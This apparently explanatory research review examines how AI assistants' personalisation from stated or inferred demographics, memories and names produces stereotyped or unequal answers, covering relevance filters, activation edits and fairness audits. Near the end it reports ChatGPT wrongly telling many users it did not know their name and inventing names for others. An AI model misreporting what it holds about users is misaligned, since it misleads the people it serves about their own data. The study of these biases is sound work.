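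In the most successful method, a separate classifier read the earlier messages and chose a style instruction, such as to be persuasive. With Qwen 3.5 27B, 179 users got a better match for every 100 who got a worse one. But the instructions also made the model less accurate, as the table shows. Accuracy fell even when the instruction was based on the user's true strongest preference (last column), so wrong guesses about the user can't explain the whole loss.

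| Test | No personalisation | Style guessed from messages | True preference given |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 57.5% | 53.0% | 55.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 81.0% | 70.5% | 74.8% |
| Questions that invite age stereotypes | 92.9% | 78.8% | 84.7% |

The smaller Llama 3.1 8B also did worse on MMLU-Pro and the age questions under every method, though some methods improved its score on TruthfulQA. None of the instructions mentioned anyone's age, so the losses on the age questions are especially hard to reconcile with the idea that style and content are separate.

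These models adapted their style while working out the answer. Identity-Robust Generation restyles a finished answer and then checks the result, which should be safer. Zhang and colleagues compared the two approaches for users with a high-school education and users with a PhD, measuring style with a readability formula based on word and sentence length. An ordinary style instruction increased the bias score on TruthfulQA and AmbigQA, whereas restyling afterwards produced a large difference in readability and kept the bias low.

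That is encouraging, but it covers only two levels of education, and the restyling itself is a demographic generalisation. Some people who left school at 18 read technical prose for pleasure. A user's own messages are a better guide, especially as they accumulate. In the experiment by Spohn and colleagues, the ratio of better to worse matches rose from 1.52 with one earlier conversation to 2.21 with four. A system could learn a user's style from those conversations and apply it only after writing the answer, though neither paper tests that combination.

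Assistants that listen to speech face a related problem, because a voice usually suggests the speaker's sex and rough age. In *Personalization Without Stereotyping* (October 2026), Ambilduke, Brun and colleagues tested eight speech models. In one task, a model heard a speaker and chose between a continuation that fitted a stereotype and one that contradicted it. In another, the speaker asked for a personalised answer, and the model had to pick the version of a product or the health advice that matched the speaker's sex.

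Models that stereotyped less by gender also tended to personalise less, and the pattern for age was similar but weaker. Some models seemed fair only because they made little use of the speaker's voice. Qwen3-Omni correctly identified most elderly speakers by voice, yet chose the stereotyped continuation 53% of the time, close to an even split. When the prompt stated that the speaker was elderly, it chose that continuation 85% of the time. Across the eight models, stating the speaker's group increased stereotyped choices by about 20 points for elderly speakers and 5 points for women. It also made the models much better at personalising when asked.

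The trade-off is only a tendency, seen in eight models tested with synthetic voices. If it holds, it supports using a relevance filter, because a developer who adjusts a model's overall sensitivity to gender has to accept either more stereotyping or less personalisation. A filter could supply the speaker's sex for a question about razors and withhold it for one about careers. It would also have to deal with gender cues in the voice, and Ambilduke and colleagues did not test such a filter.

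### Choosing among stored memories

Identity-Robust Generation works on the message a user has just typed. Much of an assistant's information about the user comes from memory, where a filter has to choose from a list of stored facts. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models without such a filter, giving them questions along with remembered facts from unrelated parts of the user's life. Those facts distorted the median model's answers in 53% of cases. The team had searched for combinations of questions and facts that cause this problem, so the figure shows how vulnerable the models are, and failures in everyday use are presumably rarer.

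The simplest filter compares the meaning of each memory with the meaning of the question and drops any that aren't close enough. Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried this on the same test with seven models in *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*. The share of distorted answers fell from 56.2% to 24.4%. But on a separate set of questions that required a memory, the share of answers that failed to use it properly rose from 23.3% to 71.3%. Closeness of meaning is a poor measure of relevance. For example, a note that the user's baby is due in May has little in common with a question about headaches, but it should change the advice about ibuprofen.

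Hannoon and colleagues got a better balance by keeping every memory and sorting the list under headings such as health, finance and family. Distorted answers fell by 8.8 points on average, and failures to use a helpful memory also fell slightly, to 20.7%. The gain is modest, and the model still reads everything, so this method doesn't withhold information.

A more selective filter uses a language model to choose which memories to pass on. *Memadapter* (2026) includes a prompt in which the model receives the question and the retrieved memories, and returns the reference numbers of the useful ones. The software can then drop the rest before they reach the main model. This is close to what Identity-Robust Generation does with a message. The selection adds an extra step for every question.

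Another approach attaches warnings to memories. *How Implicit Bias Accumulates and Propagates in LLM Long-term Memory* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied assistants whose users mixed prejudiced stories into ordinary requests, for example blaming a setback at work on some group. Over 100 exchanges, these stories made many assistants less fair when they later estimated salaries or creditworthiness. The team added a second model, with no memory of its own, to inspect the memories and tag the biased ones with the kind of prejudice and the group it favoured.

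With DeepSeek V3.1 as the inspector, the growth in bias fell by 43% to 55%, depending on the assistant and its memory system. A fixed instruction to stay neutral reduced it less, partly because it led the model to overcompensate in favour of marginalised groups. With the much smaller Llama 3.2 3B as the inspector, the results ranged from a 31% reduction to an 11% increase, which suggests that how well a filter works depends on the model that runs it. Ma and colleagues studied prejudice against other people, so their results don't show that tags would stop an assistant from stereotyping its own user.

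Some systems that appear to filter user information only instruct the model not to use it. *Reglos* (2026), a memory system from November, gives its model a policy that forbids assuming preferences from demographics or stereotypes. The policy also forbids relying on "anything the user asked to forget (listed below)", so the forgotten details are still in the text that the model reads.

### Who decides what is relevant

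Relevance has no agreed definition, and different rules can treat the same fact in opposite ways. Suppose Dorothy, who has type 2 diabetes, asks for ideas for a birthday dinner. The rule in *Learning Personalized Memory Gating from Delayed One-Sided Feedback* (2026) is to store whatever is lasting and specific to the user, including health, so her diagnosis would be available for this question and every later one. *InferPriv* (2026), a test of whether assistants reveal sensitive facts in routine messages, counts a constraint as necessary only if the user has stated it. Under that rule, a note that Dorothy avoids sugar would count but the diagnosis alone would not, because the assistant may infer a need she doesn't have. The test in Identity-Robust Generation would probably keep the diagnosis, since removing it changes what information the answer needs.

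A language model used to filter user information may share the bias it is meant to remove. A model that associates women with crafts could treat a user's sex as relevant when she asks how to earn extra money. It would then pass her sex on, and the answer would follow the stereotype. Models can also be poor at identifying relevant information in general. In one test, group membership mattered in half the questions, but GPT-5.6 Luna classified it as relevant in nearly all of them.

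Human judges don't settle what is relevant either. Yoon and colleagues had people label which preferences suited which messages, but kept only the clear cases and dropped those where judgments might vary between cultures. This makes the test reliable but leaves out the hardest cases. People disagree, for instance, about whether a user's religion is relevant to dating advice, and the user's opinion may be the only one that should count.

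Ambilduke and colleagues take roughly that view, treating demographic personalisation as appropriate only when the user requests it. The rule is clear, but it doesn't help people who don't know that an attribute matters. Identity-Robust Generation, by contrast, can delete something the user typed on purpose. If someone writes that they are autistic and asks whether to join colleagues for drinks, the filter might remove the disclosure as irrelevant, leaving them with a generic answer. The assistant could reduce this problem by showing what it had left out and offering to put it back.

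A filter that keeps an irrelevant attribute might make an answer somewhat stereotyped, but one that removes a relevant attribute could make medical advice dangerous. Zhang and colleagues tell their filter to keep any term whose relevance is unclear, which is sensible for medicine. For salary advice, the same rule lets through the attributes most likely to cause bias, so a developer might want a different default for each subject. Vijjini and colleagues found that telling a model the user was a minor usually made it more careful with harmful requests, which is a reason to keep age by default for such requests.

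Even a perfect filter controls only which facts the model sees, not how it uses them. Some savings accounts have age limits, so Dorothy's age is relevant to her question about the £5,000. But the model can also use her age to decide how much financial detail she can follow. One way to avoid this is to pass on a narrower fact than the attribute itself. "Should avoid ibuprofen" is enough for the question about painkillers, and it reveals much less than "is pregnant", because people avoid ibuprofen for many reasons. Some other program would still have to read the full record to work out the narrower fact, and it would have to do so without stereotyping.

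## Whether a withheld attribute stays hidden

A filter that deletes "is pregnant" from an assistant's notes may still leave last week's question about cots, which hints at the same thing. Withholding guarantees equal answers only if no such cues remain, and they are hard to avoid. Some hobbies, worries, favourite foods, spellings and turns of phrase are more common in one group than in another. Language models are trained to predict text, and they predict it better if they infer who is likely to be writing, so training encourages them to use these cues.

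### How much of the gap a guess restores

In the earlier example, an assistant estimates how much financial detail users can follow, and the users fall into two age groups of equal size. If it knows only a user's age group, it gives older users a score of 40 and younger users a score of 60, a gap of 20 points. Suppose a developer deletes everyone's age, but the model can still guess the right age group from the remaining text for 80% of users in each group.

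If a model accounts for errors in its guesses about age, hiding the label cuts the gap between older and younger users from 20 points to 7.2. Of the users it classifies as older, 80% are older, so its best estimate for them is 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 60 = 44. Its best estimate for those it classifies as younger is 56. Four-fifths of older users therefore get 44 and the rest get 56, which averages 46.4, while younger users average 53.6. If the model treated its guesses as certain, it would use estimates of 40 and 60, and the gap would be 12.

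If D is the gap when the model is given everyone's group and p is the share of users whose group it predicts correctly, the remaining gap is (2p − 1)² × D for the careful model and (2p − 1) × D for the overconfident one.

| Correct guesses | Gap if the model allows for mistakes | Gap if it treats guesses as certain |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.8 | 4 |
| 70% | 3.2 | 8 |
| 80% | 7.2 | 12 |
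| 90% | 12.8 | 16 |
| 100% | 20 | 20 |

Weak cues do little damage if the model gives them no more weight than their accuracy justifies. But a model that guesses with 80% accuracy treats a fifth of users as members of the wrong group. An older user it mistakes for a younger one gets more jargon than she would if it had made no guess. That might suit a seventy-four-year-old who spent her career writing software, but the same mistake could hurt her if she asked about sleeping pills, which are riskier for older people.

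### Detecting what a model has inferred

Researchers can ask a model directly what race it has inferred for a user, but developers often train models to avoid such questions. Researchers therefore also ask for text that would reveal the inference, such as a story about the user at a festival from their own culture. Another method is a probe, a small classifier that tries to predict the user's group from the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. To measure surprisal, another internal signal, researchers add the words "I think the race of this user is" and check which group name the model gives the highest probability of coming next.

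Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, used all four methods on three small open models, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B. They built 14,000 conversations from templates. In each, the simulated user said hello, with or without stating an age, gender, race or social class, and then talked about food, drinks, hobbies or character traits for six rounds. Some conversations used neutral items, such as bread, and others used items stereotypically linked to one of 12 groups, such as miso soup for Asian users.

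When the user hadn't stated a race, stereotyped conversations strongly affected the internal measures. The probe classed Gemma's user as Asian in 98.8% of the conversations with stereotypically Asian items, compared with 7.4% of the neutral ones. For Llama, the shares were 24.6% and zero. Yet when the user asked directly, "What is my race?", no model named the stereotyped group more than 2% of the time. Indirect questions were more revealing. When asked for the festival story after one of these conversations, Llama described Korean street food and K-pop. A user who asks an assistant what it has assumed about them could therefore easily be misled.

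When users stated one gender and then discussed interests stereotypically associated with another, the probe assigned Llama users the wrong gender up to 38.6% of the time.

These conversations contained far more stereotyped material than most real ones. Probes make mistakes, and in neutral conversations the ones for Llama and Gemma tended to classify users as children, although nothing suggested that they were. A probe can also detect information that has no effect on the model's answer.

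### Guesses from a neutral question

Panda, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *DAIQ*, removed the cues altogether. They gave 19 models 212 everyday questions, such as "How do I improve my credit score?", and asked for the gender and race of the person asking. GPT-4.1 named a gender and race every time, choosing male 92% of the time, often after writing that the question contained no clear clue. Phi-4-mini named a gender for only about 3% of the questions. Almost every model that guessed a race guessed white.

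The prompt inflated these figures by offering only "male" or "female" and "white" or "black" as answers. When the team added "unknown" and told the models not to rely on stereotypes, most guessed much less often, though the Llama models and the smallest Qwen models did not. In a revised version of the test, with 18 models and five attributes, Panda and colleagues found that GPT-5 almost always declined to guess, while GPT-4.1 Mini, Grok-4 and Claude 3.5 Haiku almost always guessed. The usual guess was a well-educated white man living in a city.

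If a model assumes that every user is a white man, it treats everyone alike, so the assumption creates no gap between groups. It still disadvantages people it doesn't fit, as default answers do. A gap appears only when the model's guess varies with something that differs between groups, as it often did in this test. The models mostly guessed "female" for questions about care, hospitality or planning, and "male" for questions about technology and finance.

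A model that guesses a user's gender when asked also does not necessarily use that guess when answering other questions. In three models, Panda and colleagues compared the ordinary answer to each question with the answers the model gave when told that the user was a man or a woman. The ordinary answer was slightly closer in meaning to the one for the gender the model had guessed. This suggests that the guesses influence the answers somewhat, but a small difference in wording may not matter to the user.

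### What real conversations reveal

Dialect can affect a model's decisions without any mention of race. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (Kearney, Binns and Gal, 2025) cites research in which models recommended harsher sentences for defendants whose tweets were in African American English than for those who wrote in standard English. Other studies it cites found that models did worse at mathematical and logical reasoning when the task was in that dialect. The effect depends on the task, since dialect hardly changed the university and neighbourhood recommendations that Kantharuban and colleagues collected.

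Most people's writing differs in subtler ways than dialect. To capture these differences, Kearney and colleagues used 8,011 real conversations between chatbots and 1,396 people who had reported their age, sex, ethnicity and other details. They gave two open models, Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B, each conversation followed by a new question about symptoms, legal rights, state benefits, a politically charged fact or a starting salary. The answer was supposed to be the same whoever asked, and a doctor had checked this for the medical questions.

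In some of the five areas, answers to more than half of the questions differed significantly by the user's group. Both models suggested lower salaries to non-white users than to white users. They were less likely to tell older users to see a doctor about the same symptoms, and their answers on political facts leaned more conservative for older users. Llama suggested higher salaries to women than to men, the opposite of what Sorokovikova and colleagues often found when users stated their sex. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) similarly reports that models respond differently to different cues for the same identity.

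The results look more serious if you count the affected questions than if you measure the size of the differences. With thousands of conversations, even a tiny difference can be statistically significant, and the largest average difference in salary was just over $400. The researchers had also picked the medical and legal questions on which each model was least certain, so a small influence could change the answer. And some users may have stated their identity in the earlier conversation, so the model didn't have to infer it.

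*Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* largely repeats the experiment with three other models and a second set of conversations. Even where groups differed significantly, the gap in suggested salary between the two furthest apart was about $360 on average and $571 at most. In the other areas, the models answered at most 2.5 questions in 50 differently. Individual conversations mattered far more, changing the suggested salary by up to $20,000.

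The same paper tested whether a much stronger model, Kimi K2.6, could infer users' attributes from their conversations. For five of seven attributes, including age, ethnicity and religion, it did no better than always guessing the most common group. It did better for English proficiency and for gender, which it got right 58.6% of the time, compared with 49.8% for always guessing the most common gender. In the example about financial detail, 60% accuracy would leave a gap of less than one point if the model took into account how often its guesses were wrong.

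The topics users had discussed predicted the advice better than their demographic group did. A conversation about luxury travel raised the suggested salary, while one about budgets or job hunting lowered it. When two users had discussed different topics, Gemma's salary suggestions for them differed by an average of $1,678 if they belonged to the same group and $1,681 if they didn't. Some effects have no obvious explanation. For instance, users who had chatted about pets were more likely to be told to see a doctor.

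Differences in what groups talk about can still produce a gap between them. Younger users discussed job hunting more often, which helps explain why their suggested salaries were slightly lower. But topic can't be the whole explanation, since controlling for it reduced the statistical influence of the demographic attributes by only about 14%.

If the model suggests a lower salary because an earlier chat was about job hunting, it may not have guessed the user's age, and deleting that age will not help. Leaving out the earlier chat would help, and users can already do that by turning off memory. Instructing the models to ignore the user's characteristics worked only for the political questions.

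### Longer histories

A single conversation may reveal little, but an assistant with memory can draw on months of conversations. For *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They removed messages in which people stated their age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity, then asked Llama 3.3 70B to infer each person's age group, gender and country.

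The model correctly identified the gender of 89% of the men but only 50% of the women. It placed 95% of the Indian users in the right country and 53% of the Pakistani users. It did worst with age, and did not correctly classify any of the 59 people aged 45 or over. When it identified someone's gender correctly, the first 5% of their messages was usually enough.

Its explanations relied heavily on stereotypes. It took questions about Linux or finance as signs of a man, technical skill as a sign of a Westerner, and fluent English as a sign of an American, so the people it misclassified included women who asked technical questions. If an assistant acted on these gender guesses as though they were certain, it would treat nearly half of the women as men, and a 20-point gap between men and women would shrink to about 8 points.

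Zaman and Garimella explicitly asked for these guesses, so their results show what a model can infer from a long history but provide little evidence of how often the inference changes an answer. Even after stated attributes are deleted, plenty of information remains from which a model can infer them, especially for people who fit the stereotype.

### How assistants with memory draw out more

The assistant can also prompt users to reveal withheld facts. Suppose Dorothy's assistant has a record of her railcard and tells her that a savings plan should be simple to manage in retirement. She replies that she retired nine years ago. She has now stated what the railcard only hinted at, and the system may save it.

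Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin (2026), in *Disclosure Begets Disclosure*, studied this loop with 300 simulated users, whose 24 personal attributes came from American census records. Claude Sonnet 5 played the users, who each had 80 conversations with an assistant. Four models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4-Flash, played the assistant. The assistant could read summaries of earlier conversations in one condition but not in the other, and the system kept the summaries in both. The team then measured how many attributes a model could correctly infer from each set of summaries.

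By the later conversations, all four models could infer more about users from the summaries when the assistant had been reading them. Users' opening messages were equally revealing with and without memory, but after the assistant's first reply, 18.5% of users' messages revealed the value of an attribute when the assistant had memory, compared with 12.1% when it didn't. The assistant with memory mentioned or assumed something from an earlier conversation in more than a third of its replies, and users often confirmed it.

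To test whether disclosures led to further disclosures, the team removed these mentions from the assistant's replies in ten conversations. If each mention affected only the user's next message, removing it would prevent only what that message would have revealed. Disclosure fell by about twice that much, so each disclosure seems to have made later ones more likely.

Users couldn't easily stop the model from inferring what they withheld. Correcting a wrong assumption reveals the truth, but an uncorrected assumption can be saved as fact. Refusing to discuss a subject can also give information away. For example, when simulated users declined to talk about health insurance, the model then tended to guess that they had none, which exposed uninsured users and mislabelled insured ones.

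The simulated users may be more forthcoming than real ones. In a small pilot, though, all eight human participants had more attributes inferred for the first time when memory was on, even though they were told not to state any. The experiment measured what the stored record reveals. It didn't test whether the answers became more stereotyped.

Anonymising users' messages reduced the leakage but removed nearly all of the improvement in continuity that memory had brought. It worked better to instruct the model not to state, assume or ask about a user's attributes unless the user raised them. Leakage then fell to about the level without memory, and the answers stayed just as helpful. The model may still have used the attributes, since a profile can shape an answer that never mentions it. The loop was also weaker when the system retrieved only memories relevant to the request, which is another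 reason to use a relevance filter.

### Changing what the model does with its guesses

If a developer can't remove all proxy cues, they might instead stop the model from acting on them, for example by training it further or by altering its activations while it writes an answer.

Neplenbroek and colleagues used their probes to shift a model's representation of the user towards a chosen group, by adding a pattern of numbers to the model's activations. This worked well for users who had stated their group. The model ranked that group as the most likely in more than 77% of conversations, despite the conflicting stereotypes. But withholding is meant for users who have stated nothing. For them, the team shifted the representation towards "no information", and the stereotyped group then appeared even more often in the model's answers to indirect questions.

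In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le (2026) test a more precise method on film recommendations.

1. GPT-4o writes pairs of matching conversations. Both cover the same topics, but one contains cues to a race, gender or age, such as a Kwanzaa celebration or a playground game, and the other has neutral details in their place. Each ends with the same request for five films.
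2. The model being studied reads both conversations, and the researchers record its activations at the end of the request. They concentrate on the layers, or stages of processing, through which the cues affect the recommendations.
3. They subtract the neutral activations from the cued ones. What remains is the internal effect of the cues.
4. They average these differences over many pairs. The result is a direction, a pattern of numbers that the cues tend to add. If a conversation also contains cues to a second attribute, they remove the part of the pattern that the two have in common.
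5. While the model answers, they subtract this pattern from its activations.

The last step replaces h with h − α(v · h)v, where h is the activation, v is the direction scaled to length 1, and α sets the strength of the edit. The value of v · h measures how much of the pattern is present. If it is 3, an α of 1 reduces it to 0, which deletes the pattern. An α of 5 takes it to −12, so the strongest edits push the model well past neutral in the opposite direction.

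The internal difference was closely related to behaviour. Cues that a user was Black or a child changed the recommendations of all five models tested, and the change was larger in conversations where the internal difference was larger. The correlation was highest in Llama 3 8B for cues that a user was Asian (0.87). Cues that a user was white had no significant effect on any model.

Yan and colleagues then tested the edit on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using conversations that contained cues to two attributes. At an α of 5, removing the race direction from Qwen3 8B cut the share of films associated with the user's race by 9 to 13 percentage points, or roughly half a film in each list of five. Removing a random direction made almost no difference. The edit also changed the plots of the recommended films overall by up to 9.2 times as much as telling Qwen3 to ignore demographics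 did. With Mistral 7B, that instruction sometimes made the recommendations more stereotyped.

General ability fell only slightly, with scores on MMLU, a broad exam, dropping by at most 2.8 points at the strongest setting and staying within 0.6 points when the edit deleted the pattern exactly. A more serious problem was that the edit rarely removed one attribute's influence without changing another's. Films associated with the targeted attribute became significantly less common in only seven of 18 tests, and the other attribute's influence stayed the same in only three of those seven. Removing the influence of gender in Mistral left the influence of race unchanged, but removing the influence of race in Qwen3 also removed much of the influence of age.

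That side effect could matter, because a child who asks for films should get ones suitable for children. Yan and colleagues call the method a diagnostic tool and say it isn't ready to use as a fairness measure. They also can't tell whether they removed information about the user's race or only the topics associated with it, since someone who mentions Kwanzaa might just want a film about it.

Other evidence also suggests that a model can recognise a group without stereotyping it. In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, Shan and Mueller (2025) switched off selected internal features of Gemma 2 9B. This reduced stereotypes linking professions to race and gender without making the model worse at recognising the demographic associations of names. But one of their edits for stereotypes about education increased the bias, which they could only have learned by testing it.

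### Withholding compared with editing the model

Only someone who controls the running model can edit its activations. OpenAI could do it for ChatGPT, and a business could do it for an open model on its own servers, but their users can't. Users can, however, leave out their age or turn off memory without waiting for a company to address the bias.

Withholding is also easier to check than an edit or an instruction, which an auditor has to test by comparing answers across many paired conversations for every group. Yan and colleagues didn't test whether a probe could still detect the user's group from the model after the edit. A developer would also have to find new directions for each new model and for attributes the study didn't cover, such as religion and disability.

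When a developer withholds a user's past conversations, the assistant loses information about her tastes and plans along with the clues to her age. An edit leaves all of that in the prompt, so the assistant can still use it, but the edit may remove adaptations that the user wanted. Making an exception for her would be hard because she can't see what the edit has removed. A fact missing from the prompt is easier to restore because she can type it in.

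The two remedies also act on different information. The conversations Yan and colleagues used never stated anyone's race, gender or age, so their method acts on the cues that remain after withholding. A developer could delete the stated attribute and also edit the model to weaken the effect of those cues. Neither step would correct the lower salary suggested after a chat about job hunting if the model never connected that chat with a demographic group. The assistant would do better to answer a salary question without reading the old chat.

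## How large the bias is in real use

Withholding user information takes work and makes some answers less useful, so it is worth doing only if there is enough bias to remove. Most of the experiments described so far gave a model an invented user and an obvious cue. They show how a user's sex or race may affect a model's answers, but not how often this happens when people ask ChatGPT for a recipe or a cover letter. The two studies closest to ordinary use both found much smaller differences between groups.

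### Real chats replayed under different names

The larger of the two is OpenAI's study of its own models, which Eloundou and colleagues presented in 2025 at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference. It covers six models and millions of interactions. The team took the first message from real conversations and had a model answer it repeatedly, changing only the user's stored name. Each name suggested one of two genders and one of four races or ethnicities (Asian, Black, Hispanic or White). Names were a realistic cue because ChatGPT had access to the user's name in about 15% of chats at the time, and the name was the most common item in its saved memories.

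One request from a public collection of chats was for "5 simple projects for ece", where "ece" can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. ChatGPT suggested education projects about half the time when the user's name was Ashley, but 5% of the time when it was Anthony.

Eloundou and colleagues used a language model to find such cases among so many answers. It read a request with two answers, one written for a woman's name and one for a man's, and rated whether they fitted a harmful stereotype. At first the researchers told it who had received which answer, and it rated almost any difference as harmful, even when they swapped the labels. They then hid that information and asked which answer, if either, was stereotypical for a woman. The model also rated every pair twice, once in each order.

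A model's answers vary from run to run, so some pairs will look stereotyped by chance. The score allows for this by subtracting the pairs that run the other way:

score = share of pairs that fit a harmful stereotype − share that fit it in reverse

Suppose Ashley gets education projects half the time and Anthony 5% of the time, and the judge always labels it harmful to give education projects to the woman and engineering to the man. Then 0.5 × 0.95, or 47.5%, of pairs fit the stereotype and 0.5 × 0.05, or 2.5%, reverse it, for a score of 45%. If both names got education projects half the time, each share would be 25% and the score would be 0.

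Overall, the harmful stereotype score for gender was below 0.1%. Open-ended writing produced the most harmful stereotypes, and one older model scored above 2% when writing stories. The judge also rated accuracy, clarity and seven other aspects of quality, and found no statistically significant differences between the groups. By contrast, Claude 3 Opus's accuracy dropped sharply for a less educated Iranian user, but the model was given a written biography of that user, which is a much stronger cue than a name.

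An average below 0.1% can still include some badly affected requests. If one request in 450 behaved like the question about ECE and the rest showed no bias, the average would be 0.1%.

### What the name test leaves out

The judge's ratings closely matched those of a diverse group of human raters for gender but matched less well on some racial stereotypes, so its ratings on race are less reliable. The test also covers only the first message, so it can't detect bias that builds up over a long conversation or comes from months of saved memories.

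OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT*, a summary for general readers, acknowledges that information other than names probably affects fairness too, and that the study mainly covered English text and common American names. Changing only the name may also miss bias caused by the message itself. If a message already makes the user's gender obvious, a different name may not alter the answer much, even if the model is stereotyping the user.

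The score covers only harmful stereotypes that depend on the name. A default answer that suits men better than women would count as unbiased if both received it. The quality ratings don't rule this out either, because the judge assessed each answer in general, without feedback from users on whether it suited them.

OpenAI also has an interest in how its products score, and outsiders can't repeat the analysis on the same private chats. They can, however, run the method on other chats. Eloundou and colleagues published their instructions to the judge and explained how to imitate ChatGPT with any custom instructions. The study is still the best available evidence on how much a stored name matters across ordinary requests, because no outside team has had access to so many.

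### Training as an alternative to withholding

Eloundou and colleagues also compared models before and after reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for better answers. Bias was 67% to 92% lower afterwards.

This weakens the case for withholding. Withholding the name would bring the score on this test to 0. Training achieved at least two-thirds of that reduction while leaving the name in place, so the assistant could still greet Ashley or put her name on her cover letter. Developers already post-train their models, and users benefit without having to find a setting. Training might also weaken a model's reaction to cues that nobody thought to delete, such as a mention of a husband, but the study didn't test this.

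Developers can still withhold the user's name from a trained model, which would remove whatever effect the name had after training. But that remaining bias is the most that withholding the name could remove, and the loss of personalisation can more easily outweigh a small benefit.

Training also doesn't reduce every kind of group difference. The models that favoured women and Black candidates in the hiring experiment by Wang, Shen and Thaler had all been through post-training, which suggests that training can overcorrect. A developer would have to check that training hadn't replaced one bias with another.

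Some bias remains in newer models after training. OpenAI's safety report for GPT-5.5, released with the model in April 2026, includes a harder version of the name test. A simulated user says "Hi, I'm Brian" or "Hi, I'm Ashley", the model greets them, and the user makes a request, such as for a fairytale. OpenAI chose more than 600 requests that had produced a lot of bias in an earlier model, GPT-4o mini. It considers these requests about ten times harder than normal traffic, so it divides the result by ten to estimate the bias in typical use.

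| Model | Score on the hard requests | OpenAI's estimate for typical use |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 12.8% | 1.28% |
| GPT-5.2 | 10.0% | 1.00% |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.8% | 0.88% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.2% | 1.12% |

These estimates are about ten times the figure from the earlier study, but that doesn't mean newer models are more biased, because the requests are different, the user gives the name in the conversation itself, and dividing by ten is only a rough adjustment. The scores are more useful for comparing the four models with one another, and they show no clear improvement. OpenAI describes GPT-5.5 as on a par with GPT-5.1.

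A score of around 10% on difficult requests is also high enough to matter to the people who make them. It may understate the problem, because OpenAI selected the requests for the bias they brought out in GPT-4o mini, and requests selected the same way for GPT-5.5 might bring out more.

### What people's own accounts returned

Wang, Beeghly and colleagues studied how assistants answer when they can draw on everything in a user's real account, not just a name. In April and May 2025 they recruited 800 Americans, separately from their survey of what users want. Half used ChatGPT, running GPT-4o mini, and half used Gemini, with equal numbers of Black women, Black men, White women and White men in each half. The participants switched personalisation on, asked 13 fixed questions from their own accounts and sent back the answers.

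Most of the questions asked for five recommendations, such as films, haircuts or cuisines. Two concerned credit cards and neighbourhoods, because American law restricts discrimination in lending and housing. Four came from standard tests of knowledge and ethics. The team analysed the question about restaurants separately because its answer depends on location. For the other 12, they registered 22 hypotheses about differences by race or gender before analysing the data.

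For each comparison, the researchers counted how often each group received each answer and measured the gap between the two sets of counts. They then shuffled the users' group labels 10,000 times to see how often chance alone produced a gap that large. With 22 comparisons, about one would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance, so they also corrected for multiple tests.

Few differences remained. Both chatbots recommended different haircuts to men and women, which many users would expect. Gemini also tended to suggest credit cards with lower annual fees and neighbourhoods with lower median incomes to women than to men. Wang, Beeghly and colleagues call these gaps financially minimal and the evidence preliminary. A card with a lower fee might also be the better choice. But there is no obvious reason for an assistant to suggest different neighbourhoods to men and women, so withholding gender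 could help here.

The assistants did use some information about their users. After the team excluded lists that contained only restaurant chains, 59% of ChatGPT users and 81% of Gemini users said the recommended restaurants were local. But the assistants tailored recommendations to identity erratically. ChatGPT recommended an app aimed at queer people to only 14 of the 77 queer users who asked about dating apps. It recommended Grindr, whose users are mainly queer men, to 60 people, two of whom were queer men.

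Similar answers were much easier to find than bias. Of the 387 ChatGPT users who got a proper answer about cuisines, 378 received both Italian and Mexican among their five suggestions. Four received Ethiopian and one received Vietnamese. For this question, critics who worry about generic answers seem to be right that they are the more common problem, although a user who wants Ethiopian food can easily ask for it.

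### How little users knew about memory

Users can withhold saved facts only if they know the assistant has them. Among the ChatGPT participants, 60% had at least one saved memory, but 68% of all participants hadn't known that the feature existed. Even among people with saved memories, 55% hadn't known. For Gemini, 67% hadn't known that it could personalise answers from their search history.

Some of the memories that participants agreed to share were sensitive, including health histories, illegal drug use and details about friends and children. After looking at their memories, 23% of participants wanted to edit them for privacy reasons and another 36% said they might. One participant reported that nothing in the list was true, including the name. An assistant that generalises from false memories could apply a stereotype about a group the user doesn't belong to.

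At first, 91% of ChatGPT users in the study said they would use memory in future, but only 26% wanted to keep personalisation on after seeing the answers to all the questions. Some may have been returning to their old settings, because the study had required everyone to turn personalisation on. Even so, the drop suggests that people find it hard to decide about memory before they have seen what it does.

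Asking ChatGPT would not have been a very reliable way to find out what it knew about a user. It told 39% of the users who had put their name in their custom instructions that it didn't know their name. It gave a name to 24% of the users who hadn't, and 15 of those 36 names were wrong.

Awareness may have risen since 2025, as companies have promoted memory more heavily. But if many users still don't know what is stored, relying on them to delete it will mostly protect people who already check their settings. Developers have to protect everyone else, through training or through defaults that keep sensitive facts out of memory.

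### Why invented users get more stereotyped answers

Wang, Beeghly and colleagues then tested whether the usual experimental methods would have found the same thing. They put their questions to the models behind the two chatbots, adding either a name, such as Darnell Pierre or Emily Miller, or a sentence like the one Kantharuban and colleagues had used, "Keep in mind that I am Black." Both methods produced larger differences than the real accounts had, and the differences were extreme when the user stated a group.

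When users declared a race, GPT-4o mini recommended the film *Black Panther* to 100% of Black users and 6% of White users. When they declared a gender, it recommended *Little Women* to all women and no men, and *Mad Max: Fury Road* to 98% of men and no women. Gemini made very similar choices. But when 400 people, 200 of them Black, asked through their own ChatGPT accounts, only one received *Black Panther*.

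The most obvious explanation is that the cues differ in strength. A user who writes "Keep in mind that I am Black" both reveals their race and asks the model to use it. A saved note only reveals it, and many accounts contain no such note. If ten of the 200 Black users had accounts that mentioned their race, and the note had as strong an effect as the declaration, about ten would have received *Black Panther*. Since at most one did, either race appeared in far fewer accounts or a stored fact has much less influence than a sentence in the request.

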